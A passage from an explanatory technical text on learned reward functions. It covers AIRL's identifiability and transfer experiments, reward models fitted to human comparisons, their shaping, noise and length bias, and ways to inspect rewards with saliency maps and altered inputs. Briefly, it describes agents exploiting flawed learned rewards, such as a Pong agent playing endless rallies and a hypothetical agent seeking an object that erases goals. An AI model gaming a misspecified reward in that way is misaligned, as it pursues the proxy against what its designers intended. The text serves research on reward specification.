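The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all the states that can follow s. If enough states share successors, V − h must be the same everywhere. Then h = V + c for some constant c, and g = r + (1 − γ)c, so g is the true reward and h is the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

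The condition about shared successors is called decomposability. It requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain, where two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The corridor satisfies this because the agent can stay or move. The three-state example does not, since A and B both follow S but nothing links them to S. With γ = 0.9, AIRL could raise h by 1 in A and B only, which would change g from 0 to −0.9 in S, from 1 to 2 in A, and from −1 to 0 in B. The new g and h fit the demonstrations just as well. But in a new environment where A is closed and the agent can remain in S or B, the learned reward favours B, while the true reward favours S.

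The proof also assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state. This rules out a penalty for the energy an action uses, and even the vacuum cleaner's reward for turning a dirty room into a clean one, because that reward depends on what happens during the step.

Finally, the proof assumes deterministic dynamics. On the rug, the robot either reaches the kitchen or gets stuck in the hall. The expert's probability of trying doesn't depend on which happens, so the best f must be the same for both outcomes. But g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) differs between them unless h is equal in the hall and the kitchen. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that many key results for AIRL hold only in deterministic environments.

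For an engineer inspecting the result, g, h and f look very different. Take a version of the corridor that never ends, in which the agent can remain in G and earns 1 for each step it starts there. With γ = 0.9, and without the randomness bonus to keep the numbers simple, the three functions should be:

| Function | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
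| f for moving forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| f for staying | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.9 | 0 |

Only g shows plainly that the goal is to be in G. Someone who plotted h would see a slope rising towards G and might conclude that the agent is rewarded for progress, while f mostly describes what the expert does. The policy is trained on f − log π, which doesn't show the goal either, because it falls to 0 everywhere once the agent matches the expert. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also treats g alone as the portable reward. In theory, training on f in a new environment would give the same result as training on g, because f is g with shaping. This holds only if f uses the real next state and h is 0 wherever an episode ends.

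The unknown constant also matters when episodes can end. In the table, raising h by 5 and g by 0.5 everywhere would fit equally well, but the extra 0.5 per step can then make the agent put off finishing. The *Primer* describes a related problem in software that stops counting reward when an episode ends. Some network designs force the learned reward to be always positive or always negative, so the agent learns to prolong or shorten episodes regardless of the demonstrations. In Hopper, where a simulated robot has to stay upright, a fixed positive reward for every step until it falls is enough to produce behaviour that seems competent. A rollout would make that reward look successful, but inspecting its values would immediately show that it is the same at every step. The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms in environments where all episodes have the same length.

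### Training on the reward in a changed environment

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward matched the true one up to a constant when it could depend only on the state, but contained shaping when it could also depend on the action.

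They then learned rewards in two larger simulated tasks and used them to train new policies after changing the environment. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a maze. During training it had to go round a wall on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run forwards, and the test disabled and shrank its two front legs. The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL, which learns only a policy. The scores below are true returns, averaged over five runs:

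| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL with a state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, AIRL with a state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy, GAN-GCL with a state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| New policy, GAN-GCL with a state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Old policy from GAIL, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

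In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one, while the state-action reward encouraged the agent to take its old route, which was now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward, but the ants in the other transfer tests did not move forward at all. The scores do not show whether the learned reward was wrong in places or only harder to learn from.

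Restricting the reward to states produced worse policies when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, policies from AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1,839.8, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, but policies from the state-only version scored 891.9. An engineer who chose between the two by how well they imitate the expert would pick the state-action reward, which is more likely to fail when the environment changes.

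Fu and colleagues also mention that the discriminator, which learns to correct the current policy, can forget what it learned earlier about states the agent no longer visits. This is a problem for the final reward because a new policy trained from scratch will visit those states again. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the latest one. Because of this forgetting, g may be least reliable in the states a trained agent avoids.

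### The dispute over AIRL's failures

Later attempts to reproduce the transfer results had mixed success. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined AIRL with a more data-efficient training algorithm. Agents trained on the learned reward solved the changed maze, though their scores varied widely. Retraining failed for an ant with one of the altered bodies. The paper suggests that the leg lengths in the original experiment may have made relearning easier.

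Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that the rewards from adversarial imitation keep changing with the policy and cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. However, they list AIRL among the methods that recover a fixed reward. Their own method learns a state-only reward without a separate shaping network. AIRL performed poorly in their experiments even after extensive tuning, but they had replaced its original training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own bonus for randomness.

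Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame that replacement. They prove that a state-only reward learned with SAC contains an additional term,

γα E[log π*(a′|s′)]

where α is the weight of SAC's randomness bonus and π* is the expert's policy. The term depends on what the expert does after each step, and therefore on the training dynamics. However, the proof assumes an expert who maximises ordinary return while the learner also values randomness. If both had the same bonus, the term would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. AIRL's original theory assumes an expert with such a bonus, so the result is about a mismatch between expert and learner, and does not rule out SAC in general.

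The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses fresh data from the current policy, and then trained new policies on each reward with either algorithm. They ran five tests, three with pairs of mazes and two with changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five, while rewards learned with SAC did badly under both algorithms. Rewards saved at several points late in training gave similar results, but the ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps and took about 9 million to settle. A poor transfer score may therefore come from the algorithm that learned the reward, the one that trained the new policy, or stopping reward learning too early.

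The same paper proposes replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. With |S| states and the identity matrix I, the condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

This means that any function of the state whose expected value stays the same after every step must be constant. The paper gives an example with three states, in which the agent never leaves the first or the last and moves from the middle one to each of the three with probability 1/3. All three states are linked, so decomposability holds, but the rank is 1 instead of 2. The function with values 0, ½ and 1 on these states keeps the same expected value after every step but is not constant.

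Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that large environments almost always meet the rank condition. Since P is usually unknown, they model each row as drawn uniformly at random from all probability distributions over next states. As the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I stays at 0 and the others approach 1, which gives the required rank. They conclude that noisy training, not AIRL's design, causes poor transfer, and again recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for using it.

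This model describes most physical tasks poorly because it lets the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot in a maze can only move to a neighbouring position. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

More fundamentally, the rank condition does not ensure that the demonstrations contain enough information. Suppose an agent in a building can press one of two buttons, and each sends it to a room chosen uniformly at random. Every entry of P is 1/|S|, so the rank is |S| − 1, and all the rooms are linked. But the expert has no reason to prefer either button, however she values the rooms, so her choices reveal nothing about the reward. If the buttons later lead to different rooms, an agent trained on a reward learned from those demonstrations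 could end up anywhere. The rank condition misses this problem because P averages over actions, so it doesn't show whether different actions have different consequences. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering rewards that do not depend on the action.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Skalse and colleagues advise using data from several environments, which lets an engineer avoid relying on a state-only reward. If someone rewired the buttons in the two-button building to lead to different rooms, new demonstrations would show which rooms the expert prefers. Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two sufficiently different environments, or from one environment with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, even when the reward depends on the action.

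*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for "sufficiently different". The same reward has to explain both policies, but each environment has its own unknown value function. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 32 unknown values and 64 equations, one for each state-action pair, because the two expressions for the reward must agree. Observation cannot determine the overall constant, so the equations must determine everything else, which requires a rank of 31, or 2|S| − 1 in general. If the second environment is too similar to the first, the rank is lower and some of the shaping remains undetected.

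The difficulty then becomes collecting enough demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then choose the dynamics that should most reduce their remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on how much data is needed to learn a transferable reward, with a rate that does not depend on the number of dynamics available. In their experiments, choosing dynamics this way greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

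*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses tasks in which both the goal and the dynamics can change, and describes reward transfer to new combinations of the two as unreliable. The method trains one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that it can produce a reward for a goal and dynamics that each appeared in training but never together. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated control and robotics tasks, but still needed a limited amount of supervision from the new combination.

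## Why rewards learned from comparisons contain shaping, noise and bias

Many tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate. Few people could control every joint of a four-legged robot, for example, but most could watch two short clips of one and say which looks better. A reward learned from these comparisons can still differ from the one people had in mind. People may give credit for progress as well as results, which adds potential shaping. They make mistakes and compare only a small part of what an agent might do, which adds noise. The learned reward can also favour a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour, which is a bias. Someone inspecting the learned reward sees all of this added together.

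### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the method that most later work uses. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the current learned reward.
2. The software picks pairs of trajectory segments, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better one or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
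3. A second algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far, ignoring every "can't tell".

To fit the answers, the algorithm needs a formula for how likely each one is. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the learned rewards over the two segments. The probability that the person prefers segment 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

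Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of one segment 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7, and those of another 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The sums are 2.2 and 1.2, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the person gave. It is 0.31 if she chose the first segment and 1.31 if she chose the second. A tie counts as half of each, for a loss of 0.81. Training lowers the total of these losses, called the cross-entropy.

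The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each segment. If the reward model stores a separate number for each step, a training update raises every reward in the chosen segment by the same amount and lowers every reward in the other. One comparison is therefore not enough to identify which step made the difference, and the model also needs comparisons in which the same steps appear in other combinations.

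Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. This matters most when someone presses the wrong key on an obvious pair. If the sums differ by 10 and the label favours the lower one, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but only 3 under the adjusted one, so the mistake distorts the reward less.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A typical answer took people three to five seconds.

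Developers of language models use the same formula for two responses to one prompt:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers and a final layer adds them up with learned weights to give the score. Because the two compared responses answer the same prompt x, any amount c(x) that the reward adds for the prompt cancels, so the fit constrains only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding c(x) also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

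### How people who reward progress teach a shaped reward

Shaping changes the discounted return of an n-step segment by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If two complete trajectories begin in the same state and finish in terminal states, where the potential Φ is zero, shaping changes both returns by the same amount and doesn't affect which is higher. Short segments usually end in different states and often start in different ones, so shaping can change which has the higher return.

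In the earlier corridor of cells A, B, C and G, the potentials are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. People compare a clip of the agent moving from A to B with a clip of it staying in A. The original reward is 0 for both, so the formula predicts an even split. The shaped rewards are 1.2 and 0.3, so the formula predicts that people will choose the move to B 71% of the time. If they do, the shaped reward fits their answers better than the original. If they instead judge only by the original reward and split evenly, the original reward fits better. Comparisons of segments can therefore either rule out shaping or add it to the learned reward, depending on how people judge.

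Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge each clip only by the events they saw in it, but in the racing game Enduro people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The true reward is hard to learn from because an agent that moves at random seldom overtakes anyone. The agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. For the four-legged Ant, the instructions themselves asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which also turned out to be useful shaping.

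Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. This is a narrower use of the word than the regret of a whole policy. Without discounting or chance, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(s₀) − [R + V*(sₙ)]

where R is the sum of true rewards and V* is the best return available from a state. Minus the regret is therefore R + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀), which is the return after shaping with V* as the potential.

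In a task that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2. A model based on summed reward therefore predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the steps towards the goal. Knox and colleagues also describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, yet most people would presumably prefer its driving.

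Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared segments from a simulated delivery task on a grid, and the regret model predicted their answers better than summed reward did. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is easier on a small grid than in an unfamiliar task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the value of the starting state cancels when both segments begin in the same place. Pairing segments this way removes half of the shaping term, though the end states can still introduce shaping.

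*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the algorithm learns an approximation of the advantage function. The exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, and in the paper's experiments agents learned faster from an approximate one than from the true reward. This may explain why the standard method works well even though it models human judgment poorly. But the advantage is harder to inspect than the true reward because it makes the goal difficult to identify.

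Such a reward may also fail to transfer to environments where actions have different effects. The reward model Christiano's team trained took an observation and an action as input, but not the next observation. Like the state-action version of AIRL, it could represent the value of the next state only by encoding where each action led during training.

Knox and colleagues interpret the reward models behind chatbots in the same way. A person may prefer a response that asks a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later. The score then includes part of the value of the rest of the conversation. This is an interpretation, not a finding, because both interpretations lead to the same algorithm and scores for single responses.

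### What unlimited comparisons leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards would remain possible if people compared every pair as often as needed. They assume people judge by discounted return, either without error or with errors that follow the logistic formula.

| What people compare | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with logistic errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
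| Complete trajectories, with logistic errors | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Segments of any length, without errors | At least the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Complete trajectories, without errors | At least the scale, the same shaping and rewards for unreachable steps |
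| Gambles over complete trajectories, without errors | Exactly the scale, the same shaping and rewards for unreachable steps |

A step is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can include it. The shaping in the second row must give every starting state the same potential, because comparing trajectories with different starting states would reveal any difference. Language-model comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, so the learned reward can include a different constant for each prompt.

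The first row suggests that enough comparisons with logistic errors would remove nearly all doubt about the reward, including doubt about shaping, but this depends on conditions that real data seldom meets. The algorithm has to know how quickly errors become rarer as the difference in reward grows, or it cannot recover the scale. People also have to compare segments of different lengths, including a single step against no step at all. Christiano's team showed clips of equal length, so adding the same constant to every reward changes both sums equally and leaves the comparison unchanged.

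In a task that can end, that constant can change the best policy, as it did in the corridor. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings from their environments and shifting the learned rewards to average zero.

In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds with simulated preferences based on regret, Knox and colleagues compared agents trained on the learned function with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and 73 of those followed a pattern the researchers had predicted. Trained agents learned never to finish if some loop had a positive total score, and learned to finish even where they should have carried on if every loop had a negative total. Adding steps after the end of an episode to the clips brought the score of the best action in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

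### Noise from inconsistent answers and missing comparisons

Random mistakes shrink the learned differences. Suppose answers follow the logistic formula, but a fault reverses 20% of them. With unlimited data, fitting the plain formula would turn a true difference of 2 into about 1.0 and a true difference of 4 into about 1.3. The order stays the same as long as fewer than half of the answers are reversed, but the proportions change, which can alter how an agent weighs a large but uncertain gain against a small certain one.

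People can also disagree without any of them being mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from preference ambiguity, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Suppose three out of five people prefer the longer answer. If the label records the split as 0.6, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority vote, the label is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. You can't tell from a score gap of 0.41 whether everyone slightly prefers one answer or people are divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per pair and tests reward models that predict a spread as well as an average score.

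Recent estimates of label noise vary enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the label-checking software Cleanlab on five datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
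| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures count labels that software flagged automatically. They don't measure how often people disagreed, and the highest are hard to take at face value. If someone had randomly reversed 48% of the answers in a set of comparisons, the set would be little better than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues train on individually scored responses rather than pairs. In data that began as comparisons, a decent response that lost to an excellent one would get a low label, and the software might flag that label even though the person chose correctly.

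How developers ask the question also affects agreement. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites an earlier trial of graded scoring in which Fleiss' kappa was below 0.1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It contrasts this with about 89% agreement on yes-or-no checklists. The difference is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the 89% includes agreement by chance. Two people who answered at random, each saying "yes" 80% of the time, would agree on 68% of questions.

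*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Im and Li (2025) that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data is well structured. Christiano's Atari experiments roughly indicate the effect of noise in practice. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from a program that always picked the segment with more true reward. Mistakes, differences between contractors and the uneven pace of their work may all have contributed to this gap.

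Pan's team argue that standard training forces a reward model to memorise wrong labels. They write the expected loss on a response as (1 − ρ) times the loss on the right label plus ρ times the loss on wrong ones, where ρ is the chance of error. But for a yes-or-no label, the prediction that minimises this loss still favours the right answer whenever ρ is below one half. Memorising happens when data is limited and a flexible network sees a response once, with a wrong label, and sees no similar responses with correct labels. The team's method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, beat the alternatives they tested.

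Even if people's answers were perfectly consistent, the learned reward would still be noisy for steps that appear in none of the compared clips. A table of rewards leaves such a step at its initial value, while a neural network gives it a value that depends on how the network generalises. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect on Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The learned reward sometimes captured the need to avoid losing points but not the need to score, and the agent played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting answers throughout training reduces this problem for the states the agent visits, but not for those it has learned to avoid. Christiano and colleagues also trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 answers, so the final model may fit earlier behaviour poorly.

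An inspector can separate some of this noise from shaping. Without discounting, two segments with the same start and end states receive the same total shaping, so shaping can't explain an unexpected difference between their learned totals. Jenner and Gleave found that rewards learned from simulated comparisons still looked noisy after they had removed as much shaping as they could, and they took the remaining noise to be real error.

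### How a feature that accompanies good answers earns reward

Suppose people always choose the correct answer, regardless of length, and it is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that can count words but can't judge correctness will give the longer answer a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Every label is correct, and more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of this bonus more precise. Similarly, a reward model learned from driving demonstrations would reward a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

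Real reward models can detect correctness to some extent, which shrinks the length bonus, but the bonus disappears only if they detect it well enough that length adds no further information. Duan and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy annotations combined with the tendency of neural networks to rely on shortcuts such as length and style. People may also prefer longer answers, in which case a model that fit their comparisons perfectly would reproduce that preference.

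Training then magnifies the bonus. If two responses differ only in length and are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy produces the longer one 70% of the time with a penalty strength of β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates random error and bias separately, using a true reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features. Simulated annotators add a new random error to each comparison, while a biased teacher uses the same wrong weights every time. The paper estimates that the random error makes about 30% of pairs ambiguous, though with the distributions it gives, the error would reverse only 2% or 3% of the labels. If the teacher's added bias is as large as the true weights, it would pick the worse option in about a quarter of pairs, and labeling more pairs would not lower that rate.

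Some biases are harder to recognise because they aren't always present. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state while labelling, and not just who the rater is, shifts the labels in a consistent direction. If many raters work under the same conditions, these biases would not average out.

The usual defences against noise do little to remove a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for long answers. Christiano's team trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged them. Disagreement between such models shows where the data doesn't determine the reward, but all of them would learn the same bonus for length. Discarding labels that conflict with those of similar responses has the same weakness, because labels that reflect a shared bias agree with one another. The filter may even discard the labels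 of the few raters who preferred short answers.

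## Testing a reward with saliency maps and altered inputs

A reward learned from driving data may depend on the dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. To check, an engineer can switch the light on in a recorded image without changing anything else and see whether the reward changes. But she has to suspect the light first, and an image contains thousands of pixels. A saliency map narrows the search by marking the parts of an input that most affect the output. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to find suspicious features, then altered inputs to test them. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply such tools for inspecting neural networks to reward functions.

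### Gradients, blurring and altered inputs

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive the reward is to a small change in each input. The software computes the derivative ∂r/∂xᵢ for every input xᵢ, such as each pixel in an image, and displays its absolute value as brightness. If a reward model computes r = 2x₁ − 0.1x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of the dashboard light and x₂ is the brightness of a pixel in the sky, the derivatives are 2 and −0.1, so the map shows the light 20 times as bright as the sky pixel.

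Derivatives describe only the effects of tiny changes, so a saliency map based on them can be misleading. If the reward were 1 whenever the light was brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the derivative would be 0 at almost every brightness. The map would be dark even though the reward depended only on the light's brightness.

An occlusion map uses larger changes. The software blurs one small region of the image, runs the reward model again, records how much the output changed, and repeats this for every region. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position or, if the input is several frames in a row, its motion. Occlusion works better for images whose relevant objects are blocks of pixels, such as a ball, because changing one pixel of a ball may have no effect. Michaud and colleagues also tried four other ways of tracing an output back to its inputs (integrated gradients, Guided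 Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values), but these performed poorly on their rewards.

Neither kind of map shows how the reward model uses the information. A bright patch on the dashboard light could mean that the reward goes up when the light is on or that it goes down. To find out, the engineer makes a counterfactual input, which differs from a real one in a chosen way, and compares the model's output with what each explanation predicts. This takes longer than making a map, because she has to think of the explanations and build an input for which they predict different rewards.

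Researchers often leave out that step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that had used saliency maps to explain policies. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations using versions of Atari games in which they could move the objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the bright region should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but its pattern and intensity changed with the gap's position. In the maze game Amidar, the map was bright over the displayed score. Replacing the score with random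 numbers made the agent play worse, but the brightness there stayed much the same.

These experiments were on policies, but one of the objections also applies to rewards. A game never produces a screen with a blurred patch, so the training data doesn't determine what the reward model should output for one. A large change in output could mean that the blurred object matters, or only that the network responds erratically to blur. Moving the object within the game avoids this problem because the result is still a screen the game could produce.

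### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues first examined a gridworld, shown to the reward model as greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise.

The reward model received the images before and after each step, s and s′. The researchers trained it by regression on steps from an expert policy, supplying the correct reward for each step and adjusting the network to reduce its errors. Learning from correct rewards is much easier than learning from demonstrations or comparisons, because the labels contain no human mistakes, biases or accidental shaping. Any fault in the result must come from the choice of steps or from how the network generalised.

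Applying the true rule requires both images, because the agent covers the goal in s′ when it reaches it, and only s shows where the goal was. But the gradients were far larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s, so the model must have been calculating the reward mostly from s′. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible in s′ and 0 if one is. This rule is always right in the training environment, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent is on top of it.

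They tested the guess with three inputs that the environment could not produce:

| Altered input | True reward | Guessed rule | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | Large and negative |

All three outputs contradict the true rule. The last one also contradicts the guess, which allows only 0 and 1. A better description is that the reward starts near 1 and falls as more goals become visible. The saliency map had not suggested this pattern, which appeared only when the inputs were altered.

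The wrong rule had surprisingly little effect on the trained policies. Michaud and colleagues built a second world with goals in both corners at once. There, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Yet in both worlds, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This makes sense because reaching a goal still earned more than any other step, and the small penalty for other steps favored getting there quickly.

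A different change to the world would make the same reward fail completely. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. With no goals left, the learned reward would be close to 1, so the agent would head for that object and earn a true return of 0. The researchers did not run this experiment, but the test with no goals already suggests the danger. When an engineer finds an unrealistic input with a high reward, she should ask whether an agent could produce it.

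### The score display in Atari games

The next experiments used Breakout and Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine. The researchers again trained the reward models on correct labels, with a true reward of 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. Each input was the latest four frames, at 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers used occlusion maps because objects in these games cover many pixels.

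In Breakout, the ball was usually the brightest region of the saliency map. This is reasonable, because a point is possible only when the ball is near the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the score display was the most consistently bright region.

The difference comes from when each game updates its score. Seaquest changes the display in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without reading them. Breakout changes the display one step later, which is too late to help predict the reward. When the researchers removed the display and ran the same reward models again, the outputs for Breakout stayed the same but those for Seaquest became much noisier. They recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, since real tasks do not display the reward.

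They also trained policies for 10 million steps on each reward, with and without the display. The learned rewards came from images that included it. The table gives the true return:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
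| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the display lowered the return from Seaquest's learned reward by 24%, which seems small for a reward that had lost its main source of information. In Breakout, the return fell by 37% even though the learned reward's outputs had not changed. So the change in outputs did not reliably predict the change in behaviour.

Returns fell even for policies trained on the true reward, which does not depend on the display, so something other than the learned reward must also have affected these results. The policies may have used the score themselves, or the results may vary from run to run. Michaud and colleagues give a single return for each case and no measure of spread, so the percentages are rough. The clearest result is that policies trained on the learned rewards earned between 35% and 58% of the return earned by policies trained on the true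 reward, even though the labels were perfect.

### Why a bright region may not matter

Saliency tools treat all changes in output as equally important, but behaviour depends on how rewards compare with each other. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes every derivative 1,000 times larger but doesn't change the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states sends the agent to the wrong state, even though the rewards may change only slightly.

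Potential shaping can also change the map completely. It adds γ∂Φ/∂s′ to the reward's gradient with respect to the new state and subtracts ∂Φ/∂s from the gradient with respect to the old one. If the potential measures progress towards a goal, the agent's position will be bright throughout the map, even if the original reward depends only on whether the agent has arrived. The engineer can't tell from the map that this sensitivity has no effect on the best policy.

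Michaud and colleagues suggest that better tools would account for which rewards are equivalent, and that the EPIC distance could be a starting point.

The maps can also fail to reveal faults. If a driving reward doesn't depend on pedestrians, they will be dark on the map, and the engineer has to notice that they aren't highlighted. She can only do so if the images she examines include pedestrians.

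### Copying the reward into a decision tree

A decision tree calculates a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the agent next to the wall?", so people can read a small one from top to bottom. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to an existing reward function in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which Michaud and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work to their own. Russell and Santos then ranked the function's features in two ways. Gini importance measures how much the questions about a feature improve the tree's predictions overall. LIME fits a simple formula to the outputs around a single state to find the features that matter there. They argued that the features can be trusted as explanations if the two rankings largely agree.

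Michaud and colleagues object that the simplified copy may leave out faults in the reward. This could happen in their own gridworld if an engineer fitted a tree to the learned reward on ordinary training steps, with "is the agent on the goal?" as one of the available questions. That question alone would predict every output almost perfectly, so the tree would describe the reward as 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is what the designer wanted but not what the network had learned. To reveal the fault, the engineer would have to know what she was looking for, because she would need to add a question about visible goals and include some examples in which the two questions have different answers.

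Another option is to learn the reward as a decision tree from the start. The agent then trains on the tree itself, not on a less readable model that the tree approximates. However, such readable forms can make the method perform worse, according to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024).

### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

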